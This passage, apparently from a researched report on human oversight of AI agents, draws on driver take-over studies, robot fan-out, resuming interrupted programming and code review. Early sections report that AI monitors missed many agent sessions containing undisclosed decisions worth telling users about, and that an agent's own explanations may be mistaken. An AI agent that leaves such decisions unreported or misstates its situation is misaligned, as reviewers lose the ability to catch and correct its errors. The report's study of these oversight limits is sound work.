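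Six is a rough figure. The 46% comes from sessions with one agent, Claude Code, and several objections may concern the same decision. A small language model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched people's in only 79% of test cases. Even if the true number is half as large, a reviewer who stops after proving one fault would often miss others. The figure also leaves out faults that users didn't notice.

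SilentSwap is a better model of a record with several faults. Each example contains five changes to a program's behaviour that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. Unlike a reviewer of real work, the monitors were given the exact number of changes, so they had a reason to continue after finding the first. Even so, the best monitor, GLM-5.3 with the graph, averaged only 0.708 on a score that measures how closely the code lines it reported matched the changed lines.

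A session that a monitor doesn't flag may still contain a decision the user should have heard about. Sun and colleagues tested three monitors on 50 sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 27 of the first 50 and 8 of the second. Of the 65 sessions it left unflagged, 23, or more than a third, contained such a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna missed only three, but it flagged 89 of the 100 sessions, so a person reviewing every flagged session would still have had to look at nearly all of them. These proportions would change in practice, where the share of sessions with a problem won't be exactly half.

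Finding one fault may also make people worse at finding the next. Radiologists have studied this effect, called "satisfaction of search", for over 50 years (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*). *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. The same faint face appeared in the same place, either alone or with another face that was easy to see.

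Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% of faint faces that appeared alone in a picture and 48.1% of those that appeared with an easy face. For 18 radiologists, the rates were 68.5% and 50.0%, though Hollingworth and colleagues treat that small sample as supplementary. The drop seems to occur partly because people stop searching early. When the untrained participants missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one in the same picture. Those who tended to search longer after finding a first face also found more of the faint ones.

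Earlier studies disagree about how much early stopping matters, and searching a picture for 20 seconds is very different from reading a transcript for three hours. But reviewers may well be more tempted to stop early with a transcript, because continuing takes so much longer. If a monitor gives a reviewer one well-supported finding, the reviewer should treat it as an answer about the decision it concerns and decide separately how much of the remaining record to check.

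## Drivers taking over from an automated car

A person who has to step in while a machine is running may have only seconds, whereas the reviewers described so far could spend as long as they liked on a finished record. Much of the research on this concerns automated cars. A driver who has been reading or playing a game hears a signal, looks up at a road they have not been watching and has to start driving. Well over a hundred experiments have measured how soon drivers act. A few have also measured how long drivers need to find out what is around them, which usually takes longer.

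### From the request to the first action

SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, grades automation in levels. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car issues a take-over request, usually a sound and a symbol on a display. The car does this when it approaches something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings.

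The driver then looks up from the book or phone to the road, puts their hands back on the wheel and their feet back on the pedals, decides what to do, and brakes or steers. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), summarised in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), drivers on average looked up after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds.

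Take-over time runs from the car's request that the driver take over to the driver's first action on the controls. If the car makes no request, the clock starts at the critical event, such as an obstacle coming into view. The time budget starts at the same moment and ends when the car hits the obstacle or reaches the limit of what it can do. Studies differ on what counts as a first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts only deliberate inputs, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

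Take-over time doesn't measure what the driver knows about the situation or how well they drive afterwards. A driver who brakes immediately without noticing the lorry behind has a short take-over time. Earlier simulator research cited by Lu and colleagues suggests that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

### How fast drivers act

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average take-over times, each for one group or condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The times varied so much partly because the tasks were very different. In one experiment, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a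 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
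| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It estimates a take-over time of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent case, with at most eight seconds to a collision and no handheld device. The estimate rises to 3.43 seconds if nothing is in the way or the driver has at least 15 seconds. Urgency therefore changes the estimate by about 1.3 seconds, nearly half the overall mean.

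Handheld devices slow takeovers mainly because drivers have to move their arms back to the wheel, not because they need longer to understand the road. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the takeover request. A reviewer at a keyboard doesn't have to make this movement, so some of the delay measured in cars doesn't apply to agent review.

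Practice makes the published average take-over times shorter than they would be for a first take-over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people who have already taken over once are about a second faster the next time. Drivers also respond about half a second faster when they can predict a request.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Conditions with long average times tend to have a wide spread too, and the average usually excludes drivers who never react. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

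Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Liang and colleagues compare them with 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, for which they calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds. Some of the difference may come from driving on real roads, but the drivers probably differ too, because manufacturers' tests generally use people whose job is to watch the road.

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, contradicts some of these results. It associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations. It also associates heavier traffic with shorter times, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. The two analyses cover different sets of studies and may define urgency differently. The size of these effects remains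 unsettled.

### Seeing where the cars are and how fast they are going

Lu and colleagues studied understanding separately by removing the driving. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's position with three mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road seen from above and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. (Lu and colleagues discarded the reconstructions of two people who had used their fingers as a memory aid.)

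Participants learned some things about the scene much sooner than others. They needed about three seconds to tell which lane each car was in, and longer clips brought no further improvement. Their judgements of how many cars there were stopped improving at 7 seconds, and their judgements of the cars' positions at 12. Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip. Where improvement seemed to stop, Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from longer clips, but with 32 people they could have missed a small one.

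Speed probably takes longest because the viewer has to find a car and keep watching it to notice how its position changes. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors in the first few seconds, then switched between them less and looked mostly at the road.

The test mainly measured the perception part of situation awareness. Drivers also need relative speed for projection, which means foreseeing where the other cars will be. But Lu and colleagues did not ask which cars were dangerous or what the driver should do, so they did not measure how long comprehension takes.

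The times could be too short or too long for a real take-over. The participants were young people at an engineering university who had no other task to interrupt and knew what they would be asked. A distracted driver might need longer. But a driver might also need less time, because braking safely doesn't require memorising six cars, and the driver can often ignore those behind.

### Driving before checking the mirrors

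In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath found a similar delay when people actually had to take the wheel. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. One group drove manually throughout. The others let the car drive for about five minutes at a time while they watched the road, read articles on a tablet or played Tetris on it. Kuehn and colleagues chose Tetris because it is hard to put down. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the Tetris players to complete each action.

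| After the request, the driver had | Time |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3 to 4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7 to 8 s |
| Checked the mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 s |

Many of these drivers therefore had full control of the car for several seconds before they looked behind them or checked their speed. The results of Lu and colleagues indicate that a driver who has just looked in the mirror still needs time to judge how fast the cars behind are approaching.

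Not watching the road accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds. The manual drivers, who were warned at the same moment, also took a while to check, and the distracted drivers were at most about five seconds slower.

The late checks also did little visible harm. Collisions and critical situations occurred about as often in manual driving, and the most distracted drivers drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, which Kuehn and colleagues interpreted as caution. The automation helped by keeping the car in its lane and at a safe distance until the driver switched it off. It stopped the car if nobody took over within ten seconds, which happened with some drivers.

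### The ten-second rule

A United Nations regulation also requires automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways under certain conditions, to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver does not respond in that time, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

*Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a report for the UK Department for Transport, tested what drivers do with that time. Simulator sessions at University College London and Loughborough University involved 97 people, 87 of whom produced usable data. Each person had eight short drives, six of them with an activity such as reading a magazine, solving a puzzle or playing Tetris on a phone. After two to four minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. They had up to 30 seconds and were told to take control as soon as they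 felt ready and safe, but they were not told about the ten-second rule.

Most drivers took over well within the time allowed. The average was between 3.1 and 5.3 seconds for every activity at both sites, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. At UCL, some drivers stopped to put the cap back on a pen. A time limit that suits the average driver would therefore be too short for some people, who would still be putting things away.

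Once in control, participants rarely checked their mirrors. Between the request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds on average and at the speedometer for less than two. They looked at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second.

The department calls this finding concerning, but without a comparison to the same people's ordinary driving, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the automation. Participants had to change speed, not lane, so they may have felt little need to look behind. They also barely used the mirrors in drives where they had nothing else to do.

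Phones kept people's attention longest. At UCL, only 12% of participants fully stopped playing a game on a handheld phone and 16% stopped watching a film on a mounted one, while 90% put the magazine away. The department's summary links not stopping to quicker take-overs. Its tables do not support that for the handheld phone, which had the longest average take-over time of any activity at both sites (4.6 seconds at UCL and 5.3 at Loughborough). Both averages were about half the ten-second limit.

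Many participants tried to turn the game off but could not work out how, and drove away with the phone on the passenger seat still playing its music. The low figure may therefore partly reflect how hard the game was to turn off, rather than a lack of care.

At Loughborough, 83% of drivers stopped the same game. They had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, whereas drivers at UCL only had to touch the wheel or a pedal. Having to say so may have prompted people to put the phone down first. Requiring this would be a simple safeguard, but the study did not test it directly. The simulators differed in other ways, and only 24 people from Loughborough remained in the analysis.

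The researchers also checked whether drivers adapted by slowing down for the roadworks or speeding up with the traffic. Drivers did not reach the target speed in about 17% of cases at UCL and 10% at Loughborough. Distraction doesn't seem to explain the slow responses, because drivers in the UCL roadworks took an average of 19.0 seconds to reach the target speed after the phone game and 18.9 seconds after doing nothing.

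### Why more time gives slower but better take-overs

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with an obstacle close ahead brakes at once, but with more time can first check the mirrors and get into a better driving position. The longer take-over time then includes some of the time spent understanding the situation, so a slower take-over is not necessarily worse.

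Extra time also helps after the first action. Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would hit a stationary obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.10 seconds, and those given 7 took over after 2.89. The two extra seconds gave them 0.79 seconds more before they acted and 1.21 seconds more afterwards. At the experiment's speed of 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in 1.21 seconds. Drivers given 7 seconds braked and steered less abruptly, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of understanding more from the effect of having more room.

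When drivers have a longer time budget, they generally use only a small part of the extra time before acting. Liang and colleagues list six experiments with average take-over times for two or more budgets. The longest budget was 2 to 12 seconds longer than the shortest, but the average take-over time rose by only 0.5 to 1.0 seconds in four experiments, barely changed in one and fell slightly in another. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that take-over time increases by 1.8% per second of budget. At the overall mean take-over time of 2.72 seconds, five more seconds of budget would add only about a quarter of a second.

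Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter take-over times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations call for both a quick response and a hard manoeuvre, so this finding does not prove that acting fast causes crashes. Experiments that change only the time budget are better evidence, and Gold and colleagues' results also suggest that faster take-overs go with worse driving.

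Part of the link between time budget and take-over time comes from how take-over time is measured. If a collision comes after five seconds, no driver can have a take-over time of six seconds.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, describe an upside-down U in which take-overs improve as the time budget grows past what a driver needs, then slowly get worse as it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request far too early may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative summary and have not fitted it to data.

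The best length for a budget is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that suggest budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From ten of these, they calculate that the suggested budget leaves an average of 6.0 seconds after a take-over time of 2.65 seconds, and they conclude that this margin should be two to three times the take-over time. But in eight of the 11 studies, the suggested budget was the longest or only one the experimenters tried, so drivers might have done better with a longer one.

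Liang and colleagues would prefer a time budget that varies. The car would predict how long the driver needs in the current situation and add a margin, so a distracted driver in dense traffic would get an earlier warning than an attentive one on an empty road.

### How far the comparison with agent review goes

People reviewing an AI agent can probably also respond long before they understand what it has done, because approving an action takes one click, which is even easier than taking hold of a steering wheel. Response times would show only how quickly reviewers clicked, so anyone studying whether reviewers understand what they approve has to test that separately, as Lu and colleagues did with drivers.

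Asking reviewers whether they felt ready may not be enough to tell whether they were ready. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not do significantly worse than the others. In the UK study, drivers rated their own awareness about the same whether they had been playing a game or doing nothing.

The number of seconds drivers need does not carry over to reviewing agents, because an agent's history, unlike most of a road scene, cannot be seen all at once. Every car in Lu and colleagues' clips was visible through the windscreen or in a mirror, apart from moments in the blind spot, and where it had been two minutes earlier did not matter. Relative speed was the only thing people had to learn by following the scene over time, and it took them the longest. Much of what a reviewer needs to know about an agent also has to be learned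 by following events over time.

A reviewer has an advantage over a driver because the transcript is still there to read, but reading takes time. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a person reads about 40 words in ten seconds and about 80 in 20. In the renamed-account run, that might cover the original instruction, but hardly the rest of the evidence. Even with a pointer to the suspected error, the reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* took roughly 50 to 70 times as long as the UN regulation gives a driver.

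Experience makes the difference larger. Most drivers know motorways and have years of practice reading traffic, but a reviewer may be seeing the agent's files, tools and plan for the first time. The drivers in these studies also had only one car to look after, while a reviewer may be responsible for several agents.

Agent reviewers are also usually under less time pressure than drivers. At 120 kilometres per hour, a driver's time runs out whether or not they are ready, but an agent that has paused for approval can usually wait. A longer review then causes a delay rather than a collision, and the reviewer can often refuse the action for now, much as the car can stop itself. This is a good reason not to copy a ten-second limit into software. However, reviewers may not use the extra time to read the history. Participants in the UK study had 30 seconds but took over in about four, and drivers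 with longer time budgets generally waited only a little longer before acting.

Mistakes from acting too early can also be harder for a reviewer to correct. A driver who takes the wheel before fully understanding the situation keeps watching the road and can correct the steering a moment later, but a reviewer who approves the deletion of a database may be unable to undo it. Drivers can rebuild some of the context after their first action, whereas a reviewer has to finish rebuilding it before approving an irreversible step.

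The driving studies also suggest putting more information in the request. After the signal, some participants in the UK study looked at the car's display, apparently for an explanation, but it showed only an instruction to take control. The department recommends showing the reason for the request, and Kuehn and colleagues recommend a short but comprehensive account of the current situation. An approval request could similarly show why the agent needs an answer and which earlier steps the action depends on.

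This is riskier with an agent than with a car that correctly reports roadworks ahead, because the agent may have misunderstood its own situation. If the agent in the renamed-account run had written the explanation for an approval request, it would probably have written there, too, that it was waiting for Alex Turner.

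## Returning to a task after an interruption

A person supervising AI agents may have several running at once, unlike a driver taking back control of a single car. Whenever an agent needs attention, the supervisor has to leave other work and find out how far that agent has got. People who control several robots and programmers who return to half-finished code face the same problem. Researchers have timed both groups but have rarely managed to separate the time spent regaining context from the time spent on everything else.

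### How many robots one person can run

The number of machines that one person can effectively supervise is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The fan-out is

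FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

because one robot's full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the person can fit that many interactions into it.

Each interaction has four parts: choosing a robot, acquiring its context, planning what it should do and giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich think acquiring context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also warn that software that chooses the next robot automatically could make acquiring context slower, since the person may not know why it chose that robot.

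In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula on simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. Fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots was 9.1.

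Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking, so they calculated a measure of effort from the other two quantities. When a lower-resolution screen forced people to scroll to see the whole maze, this effort rose by 25 to 46%, and the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. They also varied the speed of two types of robot. With robots that bounced off obstacles, people kept 4.4 of the slow ones going, compared with 1.6 of the fastest, but the effort per interaction was nearly 40% higher for the slow ones. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra monitoring and context switching, which suggests that each check takes more effort as the number of machines grows. But the robots that stopped at every obstacle did not show this pattern.

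They first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone until progress stopped. This overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. An agent that can work unattended for an hour may likewise get only ten minutes before its supervisor checks on it.

### Machines that wait unnoticed

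The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem.

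Twelve people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The software's help varied by group, from a plain table of the schedule to automatic arming and firing that the operator could veto. Waiting due to lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% even with the most automated version, and by up to 67% with the others.

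More advice did not always help. Operators using a version of the software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

These percentages exclude the time operators spent rebuilding context. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. Rebuilding begins after the operator notices the problem, so it falls within interaction time, and they could not tell from the mouse records where it ended and problem-solving began. Rebuilding therefore adds to the waiting time, and they call for more research on how much it adds.

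### Eleven agents or three

Suppose agents run for 20 minutes between checks and each check requires a two-minute decision. The table shows how many agents one person can supervise, depending on the other demands on that person's time. All the times are assumptions.

| What each check involves | Minutes | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 2 | 20/2 + 1 = 11 |
| Decision and 6 minutes of context rebuilding | 8 | 20/8 + 1 = 3.5 |
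| The same, after the agent has waited 5 minutes unnoticed | 13 | 20/13 + 1 = 2.5 |

Six minutes of rebuilding cuts the number of agents one person can supervise by about two-thirds, to 3.5, and even that estimate is generous. If each agent pauses while the person checks it, only 2.5 of the 3.5 would be running on average. The person would also never get a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would keep the supervisor busy for 24 of every 28 minutes, or 86% of the time, compared with 57% for two agents.

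A 20-minute run is at the long end of what developers described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They usually gave agents small tasks on production software, and one participant said these took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Developers reported runs of 15 to 25 minutes for prototypes and among advanced users. With one-minute runs and two-minute decisions, the formula gives 1.5 agents even if there is no context to rebuild, so a second agent would spend much of its time waiting.

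The six-minute estimate may be too low. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that a single user task generates roughly 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words. Reading it all at Brysbaert's average speed would take more than 13 minutes, lowering the number of agents to 2.3. A supervisor who spends six minutes has to skip more than half of the text.

How much a supervisor gains from agents that can run for longer depends on whether rebuilding time grows with the run. Doubling the run to 40 minutes raises the fan-out from 3.5 to 6 if rebuilding still takes six minutes, but only to 40/14 + 1 = 3.9 if rebuilding time also doubles, to 12 minutes. If rebuilding always takes 30% of the run, the fan-out stays below 1/0.3 + 1, or about 4.3, however long the run is. So once runs are fairly long, a supervisor gains more from finding the relevant steps quickly than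 from agents that need checking less often.

### How long programmers take to start editing again

The best recordings of people regaining the context of complicated work come from programming. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions recorded from 85 programmers in 2005. A new session began when a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity in the code editor. Parnin and Rugaber measured how long the programmer then took to make the first edit.

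Of the sessions that included any editing, only 10% had a first edit within a minute. In about 30%, the first edit took more than half an hour.

Programmers mostly spent this time looking at code. More detailed records from 12 of them show that they made an edit without first visiting another part of the program in just 7.5% of sessions. On average, they looked at seven places. In just 17% of sessions, they eventually continued with the method (a named block of code) they had edited last. When they did, they started within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% when they had to go elsewhere first. The place where they had stopped was a good reminder when it was relevant, but it usually wasn't enough.

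Programmers checked other records less often. In the larger group, 9% of sessions began with a look at the list of errors and warnings, 9% with a task or bug list, and 4% with the history of earlier changes. Many programmers keep their own reminders instead. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes.

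The delays are an upper bound on the time it takes to resume a task. Programmers must have started new tasks in some of the sessions, and a programmer who spends 40 minutes without editing may be debugging. The editor also did not record anything done outside it, so part of an apparent break could have been work on the same problem.

### Why an old goal is slow to come back

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain the delay in resuming a task by competition between memories. At any moment, the most active goal in memory directs what a person does. A goal that the person has set aside fades, while newer goals remain strong enough to interfere with it. To bring the old goal back, the person needs a cue associated with it. The cue has to be present both when the person leaves the task, so that the association can form, and when they return. For example, an error message that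 a programmer was working on before a phone call could serve as the cue if it is still on the screen afterward.

*Task Interruption* (2004) measured how quickly 96 students resumed planning missions for simulated tanks after the computer interrupted them with a different task for 30 to 45 seconds. The students took 3.8 seconds to make their first action afterwards, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

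The students had a short warning before each interruption, during which some could still see the planning display and others saw a blank screen. Those who saw the display resumed faster after an eight-second warning, but seeing it made no difference with warnings of two or four seconds, and the effect across all four experiments was only borderline. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested interruptions of up to a minute and found that people took longer to resume after longer or more demanding ones.

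A few seconds of recall cannot explain a programmer's ten-minute delay. *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption* (2010) suggests that in many kinds of work, people mostly reconstruct the context by taking in the necessary information again. The programmers who visited seven places in the code before editing anything seem to have been doing this, though they may have remembered which places to visit.

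### Developers with several coding agents

Recent studies suggest that developers who run several coding agents both miss requests and lose context. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who could send small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Three is close to the 3.5 in the worked example, but it doesn't confirm that figure because nobody timed the participants' checks.

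Several developers had returned to a session to find it waiting for an answer. One returned to the first window and could not remember, or even find, what they had told the agent there. Seven developers kept written logs of decisions and results for each task. One of the seven relied on these logs to catch up and did not look at the code, which saves time but leaves them dependent on what the logs contain.

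Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, logs each session, and has a dashboard showing which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on six small programming tasks for up to 20 minutes with the tool, and on six others without it.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
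| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement. In Cummings and Mitchell's terms, the tool seems mainly to have shortened the unnoticed waiting. It did less to help people understand an agent well enough to correct it. Participants also didn't have to review or merge the code, which is the most demanding part of supervision, so the gain of one agent may shrink in ordinary work.

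*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample was not representative, and the results are developers' ratings of effort, not measurements of time.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes remedies that some developers found for themselves. One assigned other agents to detect when an agent was stuck, which should reduce the time it sits waiting unnoticed. Another periodically rewrote a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head," which takes time in advance but leaves less context to rebuild later.

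### Reviewers who never had the context

Rebuilding context may be harder for someone reviewing an agent's work than these figures suggest, because a programmer returning to a task once knew the context. They chose the approach, wrote some of the code and have at least a rough idea of where to look. A reviewer who did not watch the run has no suspended goal to resume, and a cue such as a file name can't remind them of a decision they never knew about, so they can only reconstruct the context from the record.

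The work has also usually changed during the interruption. A programmer who comes back from lunch finds their own code much as they left it, but an agent may have taken 50 more steps. A reviewer who followed the first half of the run closely still has to learn the second half from scratch, and may have to give up beliefs that were correct before the interruption.

The drone operators' job was also easier in that they had trained for at least 90 minutes and supervised four identical drones on the same mission. Agents may be working on unrelated tasks in different systems, and Olsen and Goodrich expect switching between dissimilar machines to require extra mental adjustment.

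Reviewers may need less time than the time to a first edit suggests, because judging an action can take less knowledge than writing the next line of code. Many supervisors also wrote the agent's instructions, so they already know the goal and can often recognise a result that doesn't fit it. A colleague who picks up the same request from a shared queue also has to learn the goal. Where possible, it makes sense to send an agent's successive requests to the same person, and to show that person the same plan when they leave the agent and when they return.

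## Code review of human and AI changes

Long before coding agents existed, software teams asked people to judge work they had not watched being done. In code review, a developer who has changed a program asks a colleague to check the change before it is added to the shared code. The colleague did not see which approaches the author tried first or why they failed. A person opening an agent's transcript has much the same problem. Code reviewers usually have far less to read and can question the author, but coding agents have weakened both advantages.

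The author submits the change as a pull request, which Meta calls a diff. It shows the lines the author removed and added, a little of the surrounding code, a description and usually the results of automated tests. The reviewer comments on particular lines and the author revises them, until the reviewer approves the change or someone abandons it. The approved change then becomes part of the code that everyone else builds on.

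Suppose a change cuts a program's timeout for calls to another service from 30 seconds to 5. The pull request shows one line removed and one added. It omits the complaint that led to the change, the other fixes the author considered, and the old service that sometimes takes 12 seconds to reply. A reviewer can read the change in a few seconds but may need ten minutes to decide whether it is right.

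### What slowed reviewers before coding agents

Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013) found that understanding the change is the main difficulty in reviewing. They observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The main reason people gave for reviewing code was to find defects, but fewer comments were about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code around the team, which makes the next review of the same code easier.

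*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella et al., 2018) examined 900 review discussions from three large open-source projects and identified seven kinds of information that reviewers asked for. For example, reviewers wanted to know why the author had made the change, or whether another solution would be better. An author can often answer such a question in one sentence, while a reviewer working alone might search the code for an hour and find nothing, because nobody wrote the reason down.

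Even before AI agents, developers often didn't explain the reasons for their code changes. Houck (2026) cites a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers in *What are code reviews even for?*. The top three difficulties in the survey were getting timely feedback, the size of reviews and understanding the motivation for a change. Only 26% of respondents said they always wrote a detailed description.

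The best-known figures on review size and speed come from a study at Cisco that SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published in 2006. It covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. SmartBear advised reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger or faster reviews. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a large change with few defects would have looked the same as one that was reviewed badly. The advice is a plausible rule of thumb, but I would not rely on the exact numbers.

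A file's position in a review can also affect whether reviewers find its defects. Fregnan and colleagues, in *First Come First Served* (2022), examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of added lines. They then gave 106 people a change with two planted defects in different files, and swapped the order of the files for half the participants. One defect was equally easy to find in either position. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. At those odds, if half the reviewers found the defect when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when the file came last.

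### How much longer reviews take with coding agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Suppose average review time rises from 10 hours to 16 at a firm that adopts agents, and from 10 to 11 over the same months at a firm that has not adopted them yet. The estimated effect would be the six-hour rise minus the one-hour rise, or five hours.

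This works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time needed for security checks, legal approval and trials varies widely between firms, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if, say, many firms adopted agents just as they were starting unusually ambitious projects.

The paper has several versions, and its results have changed as the data grew. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article from Pipeline Mag, describes the August version and reports a 49% rise in review time. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results of the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers.

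| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues (finished pieces of work) | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

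The November review time runs from submission to approval. The data are logged events, so this time presumably includes nights, meetings and the author's revisions. A 56% longer review therefore does not mean that reviewers spent 56% more time reading.

Woodruff also splits the delay into two parts. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had started. A growing queue would explain the longer wait, but the longer reviews suggest that each review also became harder or needed more rounds.

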